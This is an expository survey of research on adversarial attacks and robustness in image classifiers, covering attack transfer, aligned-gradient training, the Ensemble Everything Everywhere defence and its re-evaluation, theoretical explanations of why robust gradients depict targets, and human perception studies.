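Attacks transferred less often to other kinds of network, but their success rate rose by a larger factor. For a vision transformer, which uses attention layers instead of convolutions, success rose from 3.9% to 33.4%. For CLIP, which learned to match images with short descriptions and was never trained on ImageNet's labels, it rose from 0.4% to 11.2%, and to 26.7% when the source network's training budget was 1.

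For convolutional networks, transfer peaked at a training budget of about 0.1 and then declined. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on, so attacks on it do not alter those features. Transfer to adversarially trained networks kept improving as the source became more robust.

They also altered one photograph until the source network's activations matched those of a second photograph, then measured how similar the two images' activations were in another network, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. For VGG-16, the similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with a source trained at 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained at 5. Attacks on an ordinary network seem to change mostly features peculiar to that network, while attacks on a slightly robust one seem to change features that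 many networks share.

A person is more likely to recognise shared features. But Springer and colleagues measured transfer, not human recognition, and the two may peak at different levels of robustness. The source networks that worked best in their attacks on ordinary networks had training budgets between 0.1 and 1, while Santurkar and colleagues used a budget of 3 for the network that generated their ImageNet pictures.

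### Training for aligned gradients

All of these experiments make a network more or less robust and then look at its gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did the reverse. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and measured the robustness that resulted. Their objective for an image *x* with correct label *y* is

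$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} \Big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\; g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, *f_c* is the network's score for class *c*, and *g(x,c)* is the gradient the researchers want that score to have. The cosine is 1 when the actual and desired gradients point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Ganz and colleagues ignored length because earlier work had found that simply penalising large gradients makes a network more robust, and they wanted to rule out smaller gradients as the cause of any robustness they found.

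The hard part is choosing *g*, since nobody knows what the correct gradient is. The simplest choices point from the current image towards a representative of class *c*: an arbitrary training photograph, the mean of the class, or the nearest example in pixel space. The more principled choice comes from a diffusion model. Such a model can estimate in which direction a noisy image *x_t* becomes more probable, both in general and for a given class *y*. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the gradient an ideal classifier would have:

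$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

Ganz and colleagues used a medium noise level. With too little noise, the two terms are almost identical and a person can't make sense of their difference. With too much noise, the difference has little to do with the photograph.

They tested the networks with AutoAttack. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

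| Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | Under ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients towards the nearest example | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
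| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

The rise from zero to 24% at 8/255 is substantial, given that the network wasn't trained on any attacked images. The effect also held on two other data sets. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion gradients gave 43.5% at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, they gave 8.2% at 8/255, compared with 14.6%. Raising λ made the targets easier to recognise and the network more robust.

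This is good evidence that controlling the gradient's direction produces robustness. It is less clear whether the gradient has to look like anything to a person. The crudest guide, a single arbitrary photograph per class, gave more robustness than the nearest example, which adapts to the image. A gradient that always points towards the same photograph changes little between similar images, and a score whose gradient changes slowly is harder to attack whatever the gradient depicts. Comparisons with ordinary and adversarial training can't separate this smoothing effect from the effect of perceptual alignment. Ganz and colleagues also had to judge alignment by eye, because the field had no agreed measure of it.

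### Visible targets from ordinary networks

Other researchers changed the attack instead of the network. Many different perturbations can make an ordinary network predict the target label, and the ones that plain PGD finds look like noise. These researchers added conditions that noise-like perturbations do not easily meet.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, required a single perturbation *p* to work on many photographs:

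$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,P(t \mid x+p)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p\|_2 \le 10$$

They drew 256 random ImageNet photographs and at each step combined the gradients from 31 of them with the gradient from a fixed "seed" image, which received half the weight. They continued until the average probability of the target reached 80%. A perturbation that exploits the exact pixels of one photograph is likely to fail on others, so its contribution tends to cancel out, while a pattern that resembles the target in any image keeps accumulating.

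Every 50 iterations, they then refined the perturbation by passing it alone through the network's convolutional layers and averaging the responses into one coarse map. They multiplied the perturbation by five where the map exceeded a threshold and erased it elsewhere, which removed scattered changes that the deeper layers hardly respond to.

Attacks on an ordinary VGG-16 produced recognisable nails and centipedes. Attacks on three other ordinary networks also produced patterns, and different seeds gave different versions of the same object. The random photographs contained no examples of the target class, so the shapes must have come from the network.

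Jalwana and colleagues concluded that their result "drastically weakens" the case that ordinary networks are misaligned with human perception. This is half right, because an ordinary network evidently contains information about the shape of a nail. But it also labels noise "nail", and the researchers needed an elaborate procedure to avoid finding that noise. The published patterns show the perturbation on its own, and a person might not notice the nail in an actual photograph, since an ℓ2 budget of 10, spread evenly, changes each value by less than 7 out of 255.

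They then ran a version of the attack on the robust ResNet that Santurkar and colleagues had used, with the same budget of 40. In the side-by-side pictures, their images look more refined and coherent than those of Santurkar and colleagues. Because the network and budget were the same, the difference must come from the attack.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged over networks. They attacked each photograph separately on 270 pretrained networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network, and took the mean of the 2,700 perturbations:

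$$\bar{V}(x) = \frac{1}{2700}\,\sum_{k=1}^{270}\,\sum_{c=1}^{10} V_k(x+\eta_{kc})$$

Here *V_k* is the perturbation that the attack finds on network *k*, and *η_kc* is the random noise added to copy *c* of the photograph.

If the noise in the perturbations is independent across networks, averaging over 270 networks shrinks it by a factor of about 16 (the square root of 270) and leaves whatever the perturbations share unchanged. Each network may also have learned only part of what identifies an object, and averaging would combine those parts.

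In untargeted attacks, the original object emerged in negative. The average perturbation for a tree frog, for example, was frog-shaped and lowered the frog's contrast in the photograph. Participants who saw only the perturbations and chose from 20 classes identified the original object 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. These attacks had no target, so this figure doesn't measure how often people recognise one. Menn and colleagues report that targeted attacks more often add features of the new class.

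The shapes also make the attack more effective. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly. Perturbations of about 5/255 reduced this to 63.3% when they came from a single network and to 13.2% when they were averaged. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy was between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack algorithm. With only the background part, it was between 61% and 69%. However, the shapes emerge only from averaging across the whole collection, so an attacker working on any one of these networks would still see noise.

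Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, changed how the attack represents the perturbation. They wrote it as a sum of grids of every size, from a single cell to 224 by 224, each enlarged to cover the image, and optimised all of them together:

$$P = \sum_{r=1}^{224} U_r P_r$$

Here *P_r* is a grid of *r* by *r* cells and *U_r* is the operation that enlarges it. This changes the path that gradient descent takes, but it doesn't make any new perturbation possible, because the finest grid can already represent all of them.

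The gradient for one coarse cell is roughly the sum of the gradients of all the pixels under it. In a 16 by 16 grid, each cell covers 196 pixels. If their gradients are equal, the sum is 196 times as large as a single one, but if they have random signs, it is typically only about 14 times as large. The coarse grids therefore amplify changes on which neighbouring pixels agree. If *g* is the ordinary pixel gradient and α the step size, one step moves the image by

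$$\Delta x = -\alpha \sum_{r=1}^{224} U_r U_r^{\top} g$$

which amounts to the ordinary gradient plus blurred copies of it at every scale. Broad shapes grow quickly and pixel noise grows slowly.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also added random pixel noise and shifted the image by a few pixels at each step. The noise masks faint patterns, and the shifts disrupt any pattern that depends on exact pixel positions.

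An experiment on CLIP added the ingredients one at a time, starting from a blank image and optimising towards the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". A plain perturbation gave pure noise, and adding pixel noise during the optimisation gave faint structure. Adding random shifts produced the shapes of buildings, and adding all the resolutions made the picture clear. This is only one example, but it bears on the problem with randomised smoothing, because averaging over noise improved the picture a little but was far from enough to make it clear on an ordinary network.

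With the full procedure, a portrait of Isaac Newton optimised towards "Albert Einstein" changed mainly in the face. The procedure also worked on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven of these at once, so the attack also had some of the benefit of averaging over networks.

### A defence that produced recognisable targets

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used the multi-resolution idea to defend a classifier. The classifier shrinks each CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges these versions to the original size, and stacks them with the original. Every copy gets its own random noise, shift, and changes of contrast and colour. Separate classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each score the classes, because attacks on the final layer leave most earlier layers largely unaffected.

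The CrossMax rule combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across layers, and takes the third-highest value for each class. An attack therefore can't change the answer by fooling only one or two layers, however strongly it fools them.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best version without adversarial training combined three such models. They reported that it had about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The leading adversarially trained models at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%.

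In 400 gradient steps towards "apple", the attack turned a uniform grey image into an apple. With a budget of 128/255, it made a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. The same procedure on the leading adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model produced, in the paper's description, suggestive patterns but not real images, so robustness alone evidently doesn't guarantee a clear picture.

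Fort and Lakshminarayanan worked from what they called the interpretability-robustness hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Their own defence became a test of this hypothesis. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) describe the meaningful-looking pictures produced by attacks on the defence as perhaps the most convincing reason to expect it to hold. A successful attack with no limit suggested that the gradients worked, and robust models were already known to give such pictures.

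They found severe gradient masking. The loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared once they switched off the model's randomness. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have a misclassified neighbour within reach, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

CrossMax was the other source of trouble. It takes its answer from whichever layer ranks third, and the layer in that position changes as the attack proceeds. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made their perturbations on that version, and then applied them to the full defence. They also averaged each gradient over many random draws. In the table, each PGD row adds a technique to the one before:

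| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images and have a standard deviation of two or three points. Zhang and colleagues trained the models with the released code because the larger models behind the 72% claim were not public. The fair comparison on CIFAR-10 is therefore between 61.8% and 10.9%.

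An attack can still draw a recognisable apple using masked gradients because it takes hundreds of steps with a huge perturbation budget, and the random spikes in the gradients average out along the way. But when the attack is used to measure robustness, it has to find one of the best perturbations within 8/255, where the spikes can easily trap it.

The design of the defence probably explains much of the pictures' clarity. Three of the four copies of the image pass through a shrinking step, so the gradients that reach the pixels through them are smooth. The multi-resolution attack blurs the gradients of an ordinary network in much the same way.

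The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but it had an implementation error of its own. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation could grow to 160/255. Fort (2025) documented the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it, and the figures above come from their corrected version.

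Fort's reply addresses the first version. When he enforced the limit, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, for a stronger model than the one Zhang and colleagues had attacked. Even if that figure holds up, it is well below the original 48%.

He also argued that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count as model failures. At a lecture he showed two images attacked within 8/255, a house that the model now labelled "road" and a sea it labelled "mountain", and gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from. They overwhelmingly chose the model's labels. If an attacked house looks like a road, it is hard to call the label "road" an error. But he had selected these two images, and the argument would justify the original figure only if most successful attacks were like them. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of their own successful attacks and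 found that some perturbations were clearly interpretable, such as a cat turning into a dog, while others did not seem to be.

Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that also gave interpretable perturbations but turned out to have low robustness once researchers designed attacks specifically for it.

These results are consistent with Ganz and colleagues, who showed that training for aligned gradients raises robustness above zero. The Ensemble defence also kept some robustness, whereas ordinary networks typically have none. AutoAttack badly overestimated the Ensemble defence's robustness, but this is less of a concern for Ganz and colleagues' ResNet-18, which has neither random inputs nor CrossMax. However, a recognisable picture is a poor guide to *how* robust a network is.

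A visible target reflects the optimisation as well as the model. To attribute it to the model, researchers need to run the attack on an ordinary network too, with the same loss, budget, number of steps, noise and representation of the perturbation. Even the comparison by Kaur and colleagues falls slightly short, because only the attack on the smoothed network had to average its gradients over noisy copies.

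## Theory: why the gradient of a robust model draws the target

PGD follows the model's gradient, so to explain why the target becomes visible, we need to know how robust training changes that gradient. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, based on the patterns a model relies on, the directions in which natural images vary, and a probability model implicit in the classifier's scores.

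### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a toy problem in which an accurate classifier is bound to be fragile. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and *d* weak features, which lean very slightly towards it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

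With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04*y* and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it is more than four standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right about 99.997% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.08, which is tiny compared with the features' spread, can move the mean of the average from 0.04*y* to −0.04*y* and reduce accuracy to about 0.003%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, as long as the attacker can change the feature by less than 1, because a change that small can't push a value of +1 past zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training of a linear classifier on this problem gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and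 under 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. The averaging classifier has 10,000 small equal weights, so an attack changes each of those features slightly. The robust classifier's only nonzero weight is on the strong feature, and an attack has to change that feature a lot to succeed. If the strong feature is something like a beak and the weak ones are faint pixel patterns, an attack on the robust classifier has to draw or erase a beak.

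The mathematics doesn't imply that the strong feature is one people can see. Tsipras and colleagues argue for that separately, reasoning that people ignore small pixel changes, so a model that also ignores them should be closer to human vision. This is plausible, but it only rules out some of the features that people can't see, and people may not use the ones that are left.

They also looked for the same behaviour in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. With ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training left no weight on pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

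The toy result depends on limiting the largest change to any one feature. Shifting 10,000 features by 0.08 each has an ℓ2 length of 8, while turning the strong feature from +1 to −1 has a length of only 2. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the strong feature becomes the fragile one, because the attacker can defeat the strong-feature classifier every time while the averaging classifier still scores 97.7%. This makes it hard to apply the toy result to the ImageNet pictures of Santurkar and colleagues, who used a network trained on an ℓ2 budget.

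### The same idea with an ℓ2 budget

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses a problem that suits an ℓ2 budget, in which the two classes are normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, whose gradient is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives extra weight to features that vary little within a class.

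Suppose one feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, with the sign depending on the class. Each feature alone predicts the class correctly 84% of the time. The gradient is (1, 10), so an attacker gets ten times as much effect per unit of change from the second feature. But the classes differ mostly in the first feature, and the line between their means points along (1, 0.1), which is 79 degrees away from the gradient.

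Ilyas and colleagues showed that robust training learns the correct means but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where λ shrinks as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variance of the first feature goes from 1 to 1.19, and that of the second from 0.01 to 0.137. The robust model treats the second feature as nearly 14 times as variable as it really is, and so trusts it much less. Its gradient is (0.84, 0.73), which is 35 degrees from the line between the classes. An attack on this model moves the input much more directly towards a typical member of the other class.

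The theorem is weaker than this example. It shows only that the largest angle between the gradient and the line between the means, over all placements of the means, is smaller for the robust model. With more than two features, robust training doesn't always bring the gradient closer to that line. The difference between the average photographs of two classes is a coloured blur, so a linear model can't explain why an attack draws a detail such as an eye.

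### Do photographs contain such features?

Ilyas and colleagues call any function *f* that turns an image into a number a feature. In a problem with labels ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

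They claim that real photographs contain many features that meet the first condition but not the second. They tested this by changing the training data.

In one experiment, they rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training image from the features of a robust network. They started from another training image, picked at random, and ran 1,000 gradient steps until its activations in the layer before the output matched those of the original. The rebuilt image kept the original's label. Anything left over from the starting image has no systematic relation to that label, so a network trained on these images should learn mostly what the robust network used. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network's features. Here is how networks trained on each set performed on the normal test images:

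| Training images | Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the changed data produced a fairly robust network, and this robustness held up against attacks of up to 2,500 steps. So fragility comes at least partly from the data. The images in the last row mostly look like the random starting image, so their labels look wrong to a person, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of normal test images correctly.

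A second experiment used targeted attacks. The researchers perturbed each training image with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network gave it a target label, and then relabelled the image as the target. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. With random targets, a new network trained on it scored 63.3% on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing scores 10%. When the target was instead always the next class on the list, so that all the visible features pointed to the wrong answer, the network still scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

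The static that an attack on an ordinary network adds to a photograph therefore contains information about the target. A person can't see the target in it, but a second network can learn from it to recognise real photographs of that class. On this account, an attack on any model adds features of the target, and robust training determines whether those features are visible to people.

### How cleanly the two kinds of feature separate

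This definition does not fully separate robust from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could count as useful but non-robust if it merely combined a robust feature with a fragile, useless one. They argue that networks trained on such features would not have done well on normal test images.

They also cite Gabriel Goh, who found that perturbations with random targets leak a little of the target's robust features, enough to give a small amount of test accuracy. So non-robust features may not account for all of the 63.3%. The 43.7% is better evidence of their effect, because the robust features in that experiment mostly point to the wrong class.

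The results for the rebuilt images also suggest mixing. The robust network used to make them kept 70.9% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, while the network trained on them kept only 21.9%. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker generalisation and to differences between the rebuilt and normal images, but it still means that their filter didn't fully preserve the robust features. Menn and colleagues recovered shapes by averaging, which shows that perturbations from ordinary networks also contain some visible features.

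Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this counterexample and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of fragility.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues start from the geometry of images. Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static, and natural photographs occupy a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all such grids. Some small changes to a photograph keep it on this surface, such as turning a dog's head slightly or dimming the light, but most, such as altering every pixel independently, move it off.

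The gradient at a photograph splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, and their squared lengths add up:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

Following the gradient adds patterns that no photograph contains if the gradient's off-manifold part is large, but changes the image in ways that photographs naturally vary if that part is close to zero. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of the squared gradient equals the off-manifold share of the model's sensitivity. This is nearly true by definition, since the gradient measures sensitivity to small changes. It is harder to explain why robust training would shrink the off-manifold part in particular, since it penalises sensitivity in every direction equally.

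Their answer is that only one of the two parts is costly to remove. Consider robust training that penalises the size of the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2\,\big]$$

To distinguish a cat from a dog, the model must respond to some changes along the manifold, so shrinking the on-manifold part of the gradient eventually raises the classification loss ℓ. Shrinking the off-manifold part does not raise the loss, because no training photograph lies in those directions.

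Suppose each image has two pixels, which are equal in every training image, and a linear model outputs a weighted sum of them. Weights of (5, −3) and (1, 1) give the same output on every training image. But raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the first model's output by 0.8 and leaves the second's unchanged. A penalty on squared weights is 34 for the first model and 2 for the second, so training with the penalty favors (1, 1). A linear model's gradient with respect to the pixels is its weights, so the favored model's gradient has two equal values, like the training images.

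For deep networks, this is only an argument, and Srinivas and colleagues say that they have no rigorous proof. They do have measurements. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods at many strengths, used an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) to estimate the directions along the surface, and compared how much the output changed under random noise in each set of directions. The results fall into three regimes:

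- With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise, and their gradients looked like static.
- With more, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. These networks were still accurate, and their gradients were the most recognisable.
- With too much, on-manifold sensitivity fell as well. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the gradients became less recognisable again.

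They measured how recognisable a gradient was by comparing it with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make the image more probable. For the comparison they used LPIPS, a similarity measure based on another network's activations. LPIPS tends to agree with human judgements, but no person judged these gradients.

### Object and background

Staying on the surface isn't enough to explain why the target appears, because changing the wallpaper behind a dog also gives a natural photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, from the distractor, the pixels that don't. Consider an ideal classifier that knows the true distribution of images in each class. If all classes are equally common, its gradient is

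$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

If the background is independent of the class, it contributes the same term to every $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$. The weights $p(j \mid x)$ sum to one, so the subtraction removes this term completely and leaves only the object in the gradient.

They tested this on images of a handwritten digit with the letter "A" above or below it. The letter had nothing to do with the label. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

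This also fits the horse made of blue sky, since a background that separates the classes is part of the signal, and even an ideal classifier would use it. Srinivas and colleagues point out that data sets with many diverse classes may have no distractor, because every kind of background carries some information about the class. In that case, their theory does not predict that the gradient will pick out the object.

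### The classifier as a probability model of images

The third explanation starts from the scores a classifier computes before softmax, called logits. Write $f_y(x)$ for the logit of class *y*. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p(y \mid x) = f_y(x) - \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed using the same logits to define a joint probability of images and labels:

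$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x,y) = f_y(x) - \log Z$$

Here *Z* is the sum of $e^{f_y(x)}$ over all labels and all possible images. Nobody can compute it, but it doesn't depend on *x*, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Summing *p(x,y)* over the labels gives *p(x)*, the probability of the image itself, and dividing *p(x,y)* by *p(x)* gives the usual softmax. The negative logit is called the energy, so a low energy means a probable image.

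An attacker can therefore maximize either the logit of "ship" or its probability. Raising the logit raises *p(x, ship)*, which favors images that are probable and show a ship. Raising the probability only requires the logit of "ship" to beat the others. Suppose there are three classes, and one image has logits of 10 for "ship" and 9 for each of the others, while a second has 5 for "ship" and 0 for each of the others. The first gets a ship probability of 58% and the second 99%, so the usual attack favors the second. But under the joint model, *p(x, ship)* is about 148 times as high for the first.

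This reading only works as an explanation if training makes *p(x)* realistic. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes *p(x)* but leaves the class probabilities the same. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that adversarial training partly solves this problem. The attack finds an image close to a real photograph where the energy of the correct class is higher, and the weight update then lowers that energy. Repeating this over the whole training set makes the energy low and flat around real photographs.

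They tracked both steps over 50 passes through CIFAR-10 and found this pattern for the joint energy. The energy of the image alone, which corresponds to *p(x)*, went up and down without a trend. It may therefore add noise unrelated to the label, so they dropped it and followed only the logit. The ship images they published look better with this change, but they published only ten for each method.

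Training with random noise should also work, though less efficiently, because some noisy copies of a photograph will have high energy by chance. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on images with three strengths of noise. At 8/255, the generated objects were hard to recognise. At 16/255, the shape of a ship was visible, and at 24/255, cars, birds and ships were recognisable. The three classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean images.

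Whether an attack makes visible changes to an image depends mostly on how the classifier was trained. Attacking the logit isn't enough if the classifier is an ordinary one. When Zhu and colleagues attacked such a classifier by lowering only the correct class's logit, accuracy fell from 94.39% to 0.11%, but the changes were still invisible.

### Training a classifier and a generator together

If adversarial training shapes the joint probability only by accident, training it on purpose should work better. Grathwohl and colleagues did this with their joint energy-based model (JEM), which maximises

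$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term is ordinary classification. The second trains the model to give real images a higher probability than images it generates itself. To generate them, the trainer repeatedly moves an image along the gradient of log *p(x)* and adds a little random noise at each step, a procedure very close to an attack. The weight update then lowers the probability of the generated images, so the model gradually stops assigning high probability to unrealistic images. The resulting classifier was also more robust, although the sampling step was not designed for that.

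JEM training is unstable. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, reproduced JEM on CIFAR-10, and all four of his training runs, two with the original sampler and two with an alternative, collapsed between passes 115 and 132. His reproduction matched the original's accuracy (92.88% against 92.90%), but its generated images were somewhat worse (an FID of 44.46 against 38.40).

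Newer methods use adversarial training explicitly. Knopov describes one by Yin and colleagues, called DAT, that generates images during training with PGD instead of noisy steps and reaches an FID of about 9 on CIFAR-10. Because it uses an attack to generate images, DAT is the closest link yet between the two. But it also trains in two stages, so the improvement may not all come from PGD. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines joint energy-based and adversarial training in a method called EB-JDAT, and reports a better compromise between accuracy, robustness and image generation than earlier classifiers. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) vary the balance between JEM's two terms to see which mixture comes closest to human perception.

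*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) extends the energy-based account to adversarial training without labels. If that extension is right, the effect does not require a classifier's label scores.

### Where the explanations disagree

The feature and manifold accounts seem to conflict over the noise from ordinary attacks. If that noise lay entirely in directions where photographs never vary, a network trained on it would learn nothing about real photographs. The network trained on shifted labels scored 43.7%, so some of the noise must follow natural variation.

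The conflict may come from how Srinivas and colleagues measure the manifold. Their autoencoder allows 128 of the 3,072 directions at each CIFAR-10 image. Faint but real patterns that the autoencoder discards count as off-manifold, and these could well include the non-robust features.

They also differ on what happens as robustness increases. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, a larger budget keeps turning the gradient towards the line between the classes. The off-manifold robustness account predicts a peak followed by a decline, once the model starts to lose sensitivity to natural variation too. The CIFAR-10 measurements show that peak, which is the best evidence for this account over the simple feature models.

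Only the energy-based account implies that the choice between logit and probability should matter. An attack on the probability needs to draw only what distinguishes the target from other classes, while an attack on the logit should also favour a plausible background. Srinivas and colleagues' theorem about the signal concerns the gradient of the probability, but their measurements compared the gradients of logits with a diffusion model's estimate for whole images. The energy-based account predicts that these two match.

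None of the three explains why a long attack works. The off-manifold theorem describes small changes around a photograph, and adversarial training flattens the energy only within its perturbation budget. Santurkar and colleagues generated their ImageNet pictures with more than ten times the training budget, and the theory gives no reason to expect a useful gradient so far from any training image. JEM trains on images it generates from noise, which may be why its gradient is still useful there.

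The theories also do little to explain how parts are arranged into whole objects. There is no obvious reason why a gradient that adds eyes and fur should put two eyes on one head, and sometimes the arrangement is wrong, as in the overlapping solar dishes that Kaur and colleagues generated. They got more coherent objects by smoothing with more noise. Perhaps heavy noise hides small parts and forces the network to rely on the whole object, but neither the toy models, which don't represent position, nor the manifold theorem can be used to test that.

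## Human judgements: do people see the target?

A few groups have tested whether people can see the target by showing attacked images to participants and recording their answers, rather than relying on their own judgement.

### Naming the target among nine animals

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran the most direct test in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each trial showed an image for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen, then nine buttons, one for each class in Restricted ImageNet: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Participants had unlimited time to choose the best description.

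The images came from PGD attacks on four ResNet-50s, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each starting photograph, the researchers made one untargeted attack and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other animals. They concentrated on budgets up to 30 because they estimated that random noise of that size doesn't change what people recognise. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by about 20 out of 255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure.

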